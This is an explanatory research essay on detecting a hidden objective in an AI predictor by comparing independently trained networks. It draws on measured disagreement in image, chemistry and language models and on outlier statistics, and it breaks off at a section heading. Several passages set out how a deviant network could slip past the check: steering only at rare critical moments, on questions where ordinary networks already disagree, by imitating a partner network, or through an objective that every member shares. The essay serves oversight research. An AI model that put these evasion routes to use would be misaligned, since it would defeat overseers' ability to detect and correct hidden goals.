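# Disagreement Between Independently Trained Networks as Evidence of a Hidden Goal: Detection Power and False Alarms

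## How the comparison of separately trained networks is meant to work

Comparing separately trained networks is a proposed check for hidden goals in artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make predictions. Developers train several neural networks on the same task, ask them all the same questions, and look for one whose answers differ from the rest. Networks that learn the same task should give roughly the same answers, so a goal that only one of them has should show up as disagreement. The set of networks is called an ensemble, and each separately trained network is a member. Copies of a single trained network count as one member, because they would agree whatever was wrong with them.

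### The Scientist AI and its Predictor

The check makes most sense for a system that has one right answer to aim at, such as the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this design as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own to reach goals. The paper divides agency into three ingredients: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have very few affordances and no goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, undated), an overview from LawZero, the organisation building the system, gives a chess engine as an example of goal-directedness because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match its observations has no such preference.

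The design combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, with an "inference machine", which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the inference machine the Predictor. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which is larger for shorter theories, and the weight then rises or falls with how well the theory explains the data. The correct answer to a question is the average of the theories' predictions under the final weights. For example, if two equally short theories explain the data equally well, and one gives a drug a 90% chance of working while the other gives it 20%, the correct answer is 55%.

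The prior and the dataset together determine the correct answer. "Correct" here means correct given that prior and those data, so the answer may still be wrong about the world if the data are thin or the prior is bad.

### How a hidden objective could arise anyway

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a network's answers, although no designer specified it and the answers do not reveal it. The Predictor's training does not reward such a goal. Developers train it on a fixed dataset and give it no feedback about the effects of its predictions. But people act on predictions, so even a system that only answers questions has some influence on the world. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave the example of a system that maximised its long-run accuracy. One good strategy for it would be to make the world more predictable.

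The more general worry is that training might happen to produce a network with goals of its own. Demski (2021) argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that a rich space of possible networks contains some that pursue their own goals, and that some of these score well in training, since predicting accurately for now is compatible with almost any goal. Training searches that space for networks that score well, so there is some chance that it returns a goal-pursuing one. Demski was partly responding to people who thought that networks trained purely to predict were exempt, and he argued that nobody had the formal tools to show this.

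The 2025 paper responds to this worry by arguing that a theory with a hidden goal needs extra bits to describe the goal. Each bit halves the theory's prior weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. Planning towards the goal would also use computation that the network needs for its predictions. Demski had already disputed the claim about extra bits. He argued that a network that predicts a world full of people has to represent goals and planning anyway, and that reusing that machinery might take very few bits. He also raised the possibility that a short string of added code could turn any honest hypothesis into a treacherous one. The disagreement depends on how many extra bits a hidden goal takes, and neither side has a figure. Bengio and colleagues themselves call for more research on this, and the 2026 paper relies more on a different argument, a bound on how often training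 yields a dangerous Predictor. That bound rests on the claim that serious harm takes many coordinated errors.

### Why there should be only one correct answer

If a question had several equally correct answers, a network could give any of them without penalty. A hidden objective could then determine which one it gives, and that choice could steer whoever acts on the answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that each query have exactly one valid probability.

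They trace one source of such freedom to the definition of conditional probability:

P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If condition X is impossible according to the data, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the ratio is undefined and every number satisfies the training objective equally well. The remedy is to avoid asking the system contradictory questions.

Self-fulfilling predictions are another source of disagreement. Suppose a bank's depositors will read the answer to "Will there be a run on this bank next week?" A published forecast of 2% might keep them calm, and a published forecast of 95% might lead them to withdraw their money. Either forecast would come true if published, so the choice between them decides whether the bank survives. The 2025 proposal is to ask the question about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence. The 2026 paper has the Predictor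 estimate what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. If several forecasts would come true, code outside the Predictor chooses one using explicit criteria that people can audit.

With these loopholes closed, a network can steer only by giving an incorrect answer.

### From one correct answer to a comparison

An error is easy to spot when the right answer is available, but for most questions worth asking a Predictor nobody has it. Comparing several networks gets around this. Write the answer of member *i* to question *x* as

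q_i(x) = p(x) + e_i(x) + s_i(x)

where p(x) is the correct probability, e_i(x) is the member's ordinary error and s_i(x) is whatever a hidden objective adds. Subtract the answer of member *j* from that of member *i*, and p(x) drops out. What remains is the difference in their ordinary errors plus the difference in their steering. An investigator who sees one member depart persistently from the others knows, without knowing p(x), that something needs explaining. A hidden objective is one candidate.

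This step is an inference from the unique-answer argument, which Bengio and colleagues make about a single network. They do not propose training several networks and comparing them. The idea of comparison has a separate history, although Michael Cohen, who contributed to it, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Cohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, described a system that learns to imitate a person and asks that person for help whenever plausible models disagree about the probabilities. Demski called the general scheme the consensus algorithm and gave a version for neural networks that runs the training 100 times, with different starting points and settings, and gives an answer only where the resulting networks agree. If at least one of the 100 is honest and always correct, a dishonest one can only agree with it or break the consensus and block the answer.

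Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar idea to models that generate text or images. Their algorithm draws a candidate output from one model chosen at random and computes the probability that each model would produce it. With two models, at least one of which is safe, the algorithm accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the lower of these two probabilities divided by their average. It always accepts a candidate that both models are equally likely to produce. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.001, it accepts the candidate about 1% of the time. If it rejects R candidates in a row, where R is set in advance, it returns no output. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where s is the number of models the user assumes to be safe.

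These schemes filter answers one at a time without needing to identify which network is at fault. The check for a hidden goal uses the pattern of disagreement as evidence against a particular network, so the other possible causes of disagreement matter much more.

### Innocent reasons to disagree

Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs of the same procedure produce different networks. Churn is the fraction of questions that two such ordinary networks answer differently. Researchers can measure it directly by repeating the training.

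Too little training also leaves errors, and the 2025 paper describes two kinds by likening the search for good theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher may miss a mountain altogether, or may find it and misplace the peak. Misplaced peaks give small errors, which confidence intervals around the predictions can help to manage. A missed mountain is worse for the comparison of networks, because a network that never found a theory the others found could disagree with them across a whole topic, always in the same direction. A hidden objective might produce much the same pattern.

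Two networks trained on different data can disagree even if each makes the best prediction its data allow. Suppose two ideal predictors start by treating every value of a coin's bias as equally likely. One is given ten tosses with seven heads, and it puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 8/12, or 67%. The other is given ten tosses with five heads, and it puts the chance at 50%. The comparison therefore needs networks that share a dataset and a prior, or it has to allow for the differences.

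Numerical noise is usually smaller. Computers round their arithmetic, and parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order, so even a single trained network can return slightly different probabilities from one run to the next. This matters mainly when an answer is close to a cut-off. Badly posed questions are a separate problem, because honest members have no reason to agree when a question has no unique answer.

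The check has a bigger problem with ordinary networks. Bengio and colleagues point out that standard training often lets a network put all its probability on one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. In the drug example, one run might settle on 90% and the next on 20%, even though neither network has a hidden goal. The Predictor's training is supposed to push both towards 55%. The check assumes that all members are trained towards the same number. That assumption depends on how well the Scientist AI design works, and it holds less well for networks trained in the usual way.

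### Alarms, errors and base rates

A test based on disagreement needs a score and a threshold. One natural score is the dissent score, the fraction of questions on which a member disagrees with the majority of the other members. The test must also define disagreement, and Demski left open whether networks must agree only on the most probable option or must give probabilities within some narrow range. Dissent scores will vary even among ordinary members. The standard deviation of a score across ordinary training runs is called the between-run spread. With more questions, each member's score can be estimated more precisely, but this spread does not shrink.

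A deviant is a member whose answers are shaped by a hidden objective that the other members don't have. The check raises an alarm when any member's score passes the threshold. It has four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **A member is deviant** | Correct detection | Missed deviant |
| **No member is deviant** | False alarm | Correct silence |

A household smoke alarm has the same four outcomes. Suppose it sounds on 95 of every 100 evenings with a fire and on 2 of every 100 evenings without one. Its detection power, the probability of an alarm when there is something to detect, is 95%. Its false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when there is nothing to detect, is 2%. Making the alarm less sensitive would lower both figures, as would raising the threshold on a dissent score.

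The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports one possibility over another. For a fire alarm, it is the probability of the observation if there is a fire divided by its probability if there is not. The ratio is 95/2, or 47.5, when this alarm sounds and 5/98, or about one twentieth, when it is silent. For networks, the ratio is the probability of an observation if a network is deviant divided by its probability if the network is not.

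The base rate is how common something is before considering any evidence. In the house example, it might be one evening in many thousands. For networks, it is the probability that a training run produces a network with a hidden objective, and the dispute over extra bits is in effect about this probability. The base rate applies to a single run, so it doesn't depend on the size of the ensemble, but the chance that an ensemble contains at least one such network grows with its size. If each run had a 1% chance, independently of the others, an ensemble of ten would have about a 9.6% chance of containing at least one.

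Detection power depends on the questions as well as the threshold, because a hidden objective may affect only some answers. Demski warned that even a guaranteed low error rate allows one error at a moment that matters a great deal. A network that deviated only at such a moment would have an ordinary dissent score on almost any list of questions.

### Objectives that one member holds and objectives that all hold

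The discussion so far concerns an idiosyncratic objective, which only one or a few members hold. A shared objective is one that all members hold because of a common cause, such as the same data. If a shared objective moved every member's answer by the same amount, it would cancel out in the equation above, as the correct probability does, and the members would agree perfectly on a steered answer. If all but one of the members held the objective, that one would have the high dissent score.

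Kalai and colleagues' method has the same limit, since it fails if every model produces unsafe outputs for a given prompt. They expect it to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models. They also report that harmless models may overlap very little because of "idiosyncratic training differences", in which case the algorithm often declines to answer.

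Building an ensemble involves a trade-off between these two problems. Giving every member the same data, prior and training procedure removes harmless causes of disagreement, which makes a single deviating member easier to detect, but it also gives every member the same opportunities to learn the same hidden objective.

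## Retraining experiments on how often ordinary networks disagree

To tell whether a disagreement is suspicious, an investigator needs to know how often ordinary networks disagree. Researchers have measured this by retraining image classifiers, networks that predict the properties of molecules, and small language models. In the image and chemistry experiments, two networks trained with the same standard procedure disagreed on roughly 6% to 27% of the questions, even when their overall accuracy was almost identical.

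### Churn and its limits

For two networks A and B, the formula for churn is

churn(A, B) = (questions that A and B answer differently) / (all questions)

Accuracy limits churn but doesn't determine it. If two networks give different answers to a question, at least one of them is wrong, so churn can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove this bound in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. Churn also can't be smaller than the difference between the error rates.

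*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much churn, the share of questions two networks answer differently, can vary when one network is 90% accurate and the other is 91% accurate. If the second network gets everything right that the first does, plus another 1% of the questions, churn is 1%. If the two never make a mistake on the same question, the first alone is wrong on 10% and the second alone on 9%, so churn is 19%.

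For yes/no questions there is an exact formula:

churn = (error rate of A) + (error rate of B) − 2 × (share of questions that both get wrong)

If these two networks were both wrong on the same 5% of the questions, churn would be 10 + 9 − (2 × 5) = 9%. Two networks that are both wrong about a yes/no question give the same answer, so comparing their answers can't reveal the errors they share.

### Ten retrainings on nine chemistry datasets

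Laboratories use neural networks' predictions to choose which molecules to make and test, and retraining a network may change which ones are chosen. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how much this happens on nine datasets with 304 to 4,658 training examples each. The tasks were yes/no classifications, such as whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier.

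Prastalo and Jablonka trained ten small networks for each dataset. Each network had its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the training set, with repeats allowed, until it was as large as that set. Of the distinct examples in the training set, about 63% appear in any one sample and about 40% appear in both samples of any pair. Prastalo and Jablonka averaged churn over all 45 pairs of networks on a fixed set of test molecules.

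Average churn ranged from 8.0% to 21.8%, depending on the dataset, while the accuracy of two retrained networks differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average. On BACE, a dataset of drug-like molecules, accuracy differed by 1.8 points, but 16.1% of the labels flipped. On the most imbalanced datasets, churn was two to four times as high for the rarer class. For example, the labels in one dataset record whether a particular enzyme breaks a molecule down, which it does for 30% of the molecules. Pairs of networks disagreed on about 25% of those molecules and about 8% of the rest.

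These networks differed in their data as well as in their random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the examples. The data seem to have caused most of the churn. Prastalo and Jablonka also trained groups of five networks with different starting weights, each group on a single bootstrap sample, then averaged each group's predictions and compared the averages across samples. This averaging should have reduced churn if the starting weights mattered much, but it changed churn by less than one percentage point on eight of the nine datasets and reduced it by 4.6 points on the ninth. Averaging five networks trained on five different samples cut churn by 40% to 54%. An ensemble whose members all train on the same data would therefore probably disagree less than the networks trained on different samples did.

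In Prastalo and Jablonka's experiments on BACE, training on more data reduced churn only a little, from 18.2% with 200 molecules to 14.9% with 800 and 16.1% with the full 968.

Training two networks together and penalising disagreement between them helped more, reducing churn on BACE from 16.1% to 5.7%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used a similar method on images and reduced churn on one dataset from 26.8% to 17.7%. This seems useful for the hidden-goal check because it removes much of the innocent disagreement, but networks that learn to match each other are no longer trained independently. A network with a hidden goal might learn to imitate its partner on ordinary questions, or its partner might pick up part of its behaviour. Either would weaken the evidence from comparing them.

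### Starting weights, data order and computer arithmetic

Five years earlier, Bhojanapalli and colleagues had separated the causes of churn that remain when every network trains on the same data. They trained five networks in each setting on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They fixed the starting weights in some settings, the order of the training images and the random alterations made to them in others, and all three in others.

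| What the runs had in common besides the data | Processor | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | CPU | 7.96% |
| Order and alterations of the images | CPU | 7.87% |
| Starting weights | CPU | 5.74% |
| Both | CPU | 0% |
| Both | GPU | 3.7% |

Accuracy was between 91.5% and 91.8% in all of these settings. Fixing only the order of the images had almost no effect on churn, because two networks with different starting weights still diverged. Fixing the starting weights removed about a quarter of the churn.

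The last row is surprising because rounding differences on a GPU, the type of processor on which developers usually train networks, have little effect on the answers of a finished network. During training, however, each small difference feeds into the next step. The weights of supposedly identical runs diverged within 100 steps, and the finished networks disagreed on 3.7% of the images.

Giving all members the same starting weights and data order would therefore reduce false alarms, but it could also make a shared objective more likely. If everything is fixed, runs on a CPU produce identical networks, which count as one member.

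### When disagreement equals error

Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of the questions could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them, but in practice they often disagree on about 10%. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found this pattern on several image datasets, using pairs of networks trained with many different settings. The pattern offers a way to estimate a network's error rate without knowing any correct answers, by training a second network and counting the disagreements.

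The disagreement rate approximately matched the error rate. The error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate when the two networks differed only in their starting weights or data order, and 0.9 to 1 times when they trained on entirely different images. Jiang and colleagues had expected networks with the same training data to agree much more than they did.

They also proved when the match must be exact, on average over training runs. The condition is that the ensemble is calibrated, which here means that the share of runs giving an answer equals the chance that the answer is right. Take a group of yes/no questions on which 90% of runs give one answer and 10% give the other. If the ensemble is calibrated, the popular answer is right 90% of the time. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability

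0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

since it either gives the popular answer when that is wrong, or gives the unpopular answer when the popular one is right. Two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.18. Now suppose the popular answer is right only 70% of the time. The runs still disagree on 18% of the questions, but the error rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 34%. The networks agree with each other more than their accuracy justifies.

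The results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who trained ten networks on each of five image datasets, show both cases.

| Dataset | Error rate | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs) | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| SVHN (digits on house numbers) | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes of photographs) | 24.0% | 15.2% |
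| iNaturalist (species of plants and animals) | 39.0% | 27.0% |

Churn is close to the error rate on the first three datasets, which are the ones Jiang and colleagues studied. On ImageNet and iNaturalist, churn is far below the error rate, so separate runs must often make the same mistakes. Mislabelled test images could be part of the reason, since every network that classified such an image correctly would count as wrong. In the chemistry experiments, churn was between about half and three quarters of the error rate on all nine datasets.

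Disagreement can also differ from the error rate on unfamiliar inputs. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement stayed close to the error rate in most combinations, but not when networks trained on photographs classified cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches classified photographs.

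Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the theorem is hard to use. An investigator needs the correct answers to a new set of questions to know that an ensemble is calibrated on them, and anyone who has those answers can measure the error rate directly. Calibration measured on other questions may not carry over. Kirsch and Gal found that ensembles were less calibrated on inputs where their members disagreed more, even when those inputs resembled the training data. They also showed that the theorem amounts to the claim that a model's error rate equals the error rate implied by its own probabilities. This claim applies equally to a single network that outputs probabilities, so disagreement is not essential to the theorem.

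For the hidden-goal check, the finding still helps estimate how much disagreement to expect between networks without a hidden goal. A Predictor that is wrong about a tenth of the questions in some field will probably show churn of about a tenth there, and more on harder questions. But low disagreement is evidence of low error only if the ensemble is calibrated. If a shared objective moved every member to the same wrong answer, the ensemble would be confidently miscalibrated. Prastalo and Jablonka likewise note that their own measure can't distinguish a network that is reliably wrong from one that is reliably right.

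### Language models and outlier runs

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then fine-tune it for a narrower task. Pretraining costs far more, so few researchers have repeated it many times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public set of repeated runs. It has fifty runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). All of them use the same text, but the seed changes the starting weights and how the training program shuffles and packs documents together.

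Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds at each size, but the individual answers matched much less well. Van der Wal and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two networks agree on 62.5% of questions and have a churn of 37.5%. With two equally popular options, the same kappa means a churn of 25%. Models this small get many questions wrong, so they can disagree often.

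Kappa was higher early in training, at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, and the networks agreed less as they improved. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early agreement arose because the networks all started from the same wrong default answer.

Two of the fifty runs went badly wrong. Both were among the ten at the largest size, and their accuracy fell more than two standard deviations below the average for that size. Either network might have stood out in a comparison of answers. But the training records gave an ordinary explanation, because only these two runs had sudden spikes in the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Van der Wal and colleagues also tracked summary statistics of each network's weights, and found that these became unusual in the two runs long before their scores dropped. Anyone who investigates an alarm could check these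 records before looking for a hidden goal. Finding no such problems wouldn't prove that a dissenting network has one, but it would remove one innocent explanation.

Fine-tuning can fail in the same way. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa, an older language model, on the same data split. Average accuracy on one dataset was 69.7%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. One run identified no positive cases correctly, so that network would have disagreed with any competent one about nearly every positive case in the test.

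Average scores often hide this kind of variation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares language models trained with three seeds on thousands of combinations of a grammatical pattern and a training setup. It converts accuracy to a learning score between 0 and 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, but a tenth of the gaps were larger than 0.160. The larger gaps tended to be on patterns the models had learned poorly. These figures compare scores, so they don't show how often two models with the same score differed on individual sentences.

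*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports significant variation between fine-tuning runs on two standard collections of language tests, in both overall scores and individual predictions. It opens with an example of two networks that are each 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of cases. This is the lowest agreement possible, since two networks with error rates of 40% can disagree on at most 80% of cases, and it is better read as an illustration than as a typical result.

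McCoy and colleagues reported in 2020 that fine-tuned language models differing only in their seeds did almost equally well on the usual test but diverged on sentences unlike those in it. Churn measured on familiar questions can therefore be too low a baseline for unfamiliar ones, which an investigator looking for a hidden goal will often want to ask.

### Differences in probability

The Predictor's answers are probabilities, and comparing them only as yes or no discards much of the information. If one member gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 60%, both answers count as yes and churn is zero. If they give it 51% and 49%, they count as disagreeing even though their answers are almost the same.

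Bhojanapalli and colleagues checked whether churn was mostly an artefact of such near-ties. They divided each network's probabilities by the largest one, added up the differences between the two networks over all possible answers, and halved the total. The 90% and 60% forecasts come out 0.28 apart on this measure. The average difference was 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on ImageNet, so networks often differed a good deal in their probabilities as well as their labels. (With 1,000 classes, many tiny differences can add up, so 0.35 is not a share of images.)

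Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. For probabilities p and q it is

KL(p, q) = sum over answers of p × log(p / q)

The divergence between two networks depends on which one comes first, so Prastalo and Jablonka averaged the two directions. Using natural logarithms, forecasts of 90% and 60% have an average divergence of about 0.27. The averages for the nine chemistry datasets were between 0.38 and 1.12, so a typical pair of retrained networks differed more than those two forecasts do.

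The choice of measure changes which task looks least stable. A dataset on whether porous materials withstand heat had the highest churn, 21.8%, but the lowest divergence. A dataset on whether molecules cause mutations had the highest divergence, with a churn of only 15.2%. This is probably because the networks for porous materials often gave probabilities near 50%, where a small shift changes the label, while the networks for mutations sometimes assigned high probabilities to opposite labels. A test for hidden goals would need a separate baseline for each measure.

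Prastalo and Jablonka also retrained networks that predict a quantity, such as how well a substance dissolves in water. On average, the predictions of two such networks differed by 42% to 57% of a single network's typical error.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that five PolyPythias runs at each model size gave for the next word or word fragment, in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. The networks first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about 256 and 2,000 steps, they diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though all were getting better at predicting the text. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

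The remaining differences depended on the kind of word. Runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but much less on rare words, for which their predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. They also agreed less on nouns, adjectives and verbs than on grammatical words. Much of what an investigator would want to compare, such as names and technical claims, is expressed in the kinds of word on which runs agreed less.

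In larger systems, a single network's answers can also vary with the wording of a question. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current language models for probabilities, repeating some questions in three wordings, and compared each model's direct answer with the answer implied by its own probabilities for the intermediate steps. Across wordings, the gap between the two answers had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.64 in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is roughly 4 to 15 percentage points near 50%. Potash didn't retrain any of the models, so these figures don't measure churn. But they suggest that a single wording gives a noisy measure of a member's probabilities, and that a rule requiring members to agree within one or two percentage points would often fail for reasons unrelated to hidden goals.

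### Whether the networks were really ordinary

All of these experiments treat a network as ordinary because it came from the usual training procedure. None of the researchers verified that their networks had no hidden objective, and most were studying reliability, so they had no reason to. If some of the networks did have one, they would have added to the measured churn and made the baseline too high. That seems unlikely to matter much for a small chemistry network, but it would matter for a baseline measured on the advanced systems that people propose to check this way.

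Size is the more obvious gap, since the largest language models in PolyPythias have 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but that team has not released its checkpoints. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that larger models agree more, at least between 14 million and 410 million parameters. It is unknown whether the trend continues in much larger systems.

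The Predictor's training objective also differs from that of the networks in these experiments. If training made the Predictor average over competing explanations, as intended, separately trained Predictors would agree more closely than these networks do. Nobody has published churn figures for such a system.

### From pairs to ensembles

Churn measures disagreement between two networks, but the check compares several, and adding networks makes it more likely that at least one gives a different answer. Watson-Daniels and colleagues define a set's "ambiguity" as the share of questions on which at least two of its models disagree. Churn alone doesn't determine ambiguity, which also depends on how the unstable answers are spread across the questions.

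This calculation assumes that ordinary members answering yes/no questions err independently of one another, and that any two disagree on 10% of the questions (a churn of 10%). It also assumes initially that every question is equally unstable, so each member has the same small chance *m* of giving the less popular answer. Two members disagree when exactly one gives the less popular answer, so 2*m*(1 − *m*) = 0.10 and *m* = 5.3%. All *n* members agree with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ + *m*ⁿ. With five members this is 76%, so the members are not unanimous on 24% of the questions. With ten members, they are not unanimous on 42%.

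Suppose instead that every member picks at random between two answers on the same fifth of the questions, and that all members agree on the rest. Two members disagree on half of the random questions, so churn is again 10%. Five members all give the same answer to a random question one time in 16, so at least one member dissents on 0.2 × 15/16, or about 19%, of all the questions. With ten members the figure is about 20%, which is the limit because members never disagree on the other questions.

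| Members | Some member dissents, all questions equally unstable | Some member dissents, a fifth are coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 24% | 19% |
| 10 | 42% | 20% |
| 20 | 66% | 20% |

The two columns match for three members because a split among three is always two against one, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree. With more members, a split can be lopsided or even, so the columns differ. If average churn is 10%, the share of questions with some dissent must lie between 17% and 25% for five members, and between 18% and 50% for ten, however the instability is spread and whether or not the members err independently.

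Real questions seem to fall between the two patterns. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked their test molecules by how often the ten networks disagreed about them, and found that the most unstable 30% accounted for 58% to 100% of all flips, depending on the dataset. This overstates how concentrated the instability is, because the same ten networks supplied both the ranking and the flips. Even if every molecule were equally unstable, chance alone would put about three quarters of the flips in the top 30% when churn is 10%. Ranking the molecules with one extra retraining gives better evidence. It placed 48% to 83% of the flips in the top 30%, whereas equal instability would place at most about 43% there, with ties broken at random. Some molecules are therefore less stable than others, although on several datasets the instability is not confined to a small group.

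An alarm that sounds whenever any member disagrees would be useless under either pattern, because ordinary networks would almost always set it off. With ten ordinary members and 20 questions, the chance of complete agreement is about 1.2% in the coin-flip case and about 0.002% if all questions are equally unstable. The check therefore needs a score that adds up disagreement over many questions.

Dissent scores have a similar problem. With ten members and the same 10% churn, an ordinary member's expected dissent score is 5.3% if every question is equally unstable. In the coin-flip case it is 10%, because the member opposes the majority on half of the coin flips. A threshold of 8% would be above the normal score in one ensemble and below it in the other, so the investigator can't set a threshold from churn alone. The investigator also needs to know the variation between runs, which limits detection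 power no matter how many questions there are.

False alarms also become more likely as members are added. Suppose an ordinary member's score has a 2% chance of passing the threshold. The chance that at least one score passes is then at most 10% in an ensemble of five and 20% in an ensemble of ten. If the scores were independent, the figures would be 9.6% and 18.3%. To keep the rate for an ensemble of ten at 2%, the investigator could raise the threshold until each member had a 0.2% chance of passing it, but a deviant would then have to dissent more often to be noticed.

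Another option is to leave out the questions on which ordinary networks are known to be unstable. If one extra retraining is as informative as it was in the chemistry experiments, dropping the least stable 30% of questions would reduce a churn of 10% to between 2.4% and 7.4% on the rest. Dissent on the remaining questions would be more surprising and therefore more informative. However, a hidden objective may act on exactly the questions that were dropped, because a small influence is enough to change the answer when the evidence is balanced, which is also when ordinary networks disagree.

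## Statistical theory of finding one deviant network

Suppose developers train ten networks on the same task. One disagrees with the majority on 7% of the questions, and the other nine average 5%. How surprising that gap is depends less on the number of questions than on how much ordinary networks' disagreement rates vary from run to run and whether the investigator suspected that network before seeing the rates.

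### How many members it takes

Two members can disagree, but nothing in their answers shows which of them is the unusual one. With three members, any yes/no question that splits them leaves one against two, so an investigator can count how often each is the odd one out. The disagreement rates of the pairs contain the same information. Say A and B disagree on 12% of the questions, A and C on 12%, and B and C on 8%. Each split involves exactly two of the three pairs, so

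A alone = (12 + 12 − 8) / 2 = 8%

and B and C are each alone on 4%.

This only works if most members are ordinary. In a group of three, two deviants with the same goal would outvote the ordinary member. Guarding against *k* such deviants takes at least 2*k* + 1 members.

A rank test can show, with very few assumptions, that a network's dissent score is surprising and not just the highest in the group. Suppose the developers plan to deploy one particular network, train the others only for comparison, and name the first as the suspect before looking at any scores. Suppose also that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that if no member is deviant, the suspect is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it has the highest dissent score of M members is then 1/M. This is also the smallest p-value the test can give (a p-value is the probability of a result at least this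 extreme when no member is deviant). A p-value of 5% therefore needs 20 members, and 1% needs 100. Asking more questions doesn't lower this limit, because ten networks have only ten ranks however many questions they answer.

Exchangeability is easy to lose. If the developers trained the suspect longer than the others, or chose it as the most accurate of several runs, it might rank first or last for that reason.

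If the investigator picks the highest-scoring network after seeing the scores, its rank is not evidence that it is deviant, because some network always ranks first. The evidence has to come from the size of the gap between its score and the others, and judging that gap requires an assumption about how ordinary networks' scores are distributed.

### Grubbs's test with few members

NIST, the US standards agency, describes a common test for a single outlier in its statistics handbook. Grubbs's test, in the version for an unusually high value, computes

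G = (highest score − mean score) / (standard deviation of all the scores)

and raises an alarm if G is above a critical value:

critical G = (M − 1)/√M × √(t² / (M − 2 + t²))

Here *t* is the value that a t distribution with M − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/M, where α is the false-alarm rate. Dividing α by M corrects for picking the most extreme of M candidates. The t distribution resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, because a standard deviation estimated from a few scores is uncertain. The test assumes that ordinary scores follow a normal distribution.

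With three members, the test has almost no power. The outlier's own score enters the standard deviation, so a larger deviation increases both the numerator and the denominator of G. GraphPad, which makes statistics software, notes that G can't exceed 1.155 for any three values. The critical value for three scores in LibreTexts' *Critical Values for Grubb's Test* is also 1.155, at both the 5% and the 1% level.

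Before rounding, the ceiling is 1.1547 and the critical value for a high score at the 5% level is 1.1531. An alarm is therefore possible, but only if the distance from the highest score to the midpoint of the other two is more than 16 times the gap between those two. If two members dissent on 5.0% and 5.5% of the questions, the third has to dissent on more than 13.5% to raise an alarm. A deviant whose expected score is two between-run spreads above the others' would raise an alarm about 7% of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate of 5%. At ten spreads, it would raise one only about a third of the time.

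An ensemble of ten has a wider gap between the ceiling, 2.85, and the critical value, 2.18. But if two members are deviant, each raises the mean and the standard deviation, which helps hide the other. An extension of the test, also in the NIST handbook, looks for several outliers, up to a number set in advance, by repeatedly removing the most extreme score and recalculating. Its critical values are reasonably accurate only with about 15 or more scores.

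### The size of the gap

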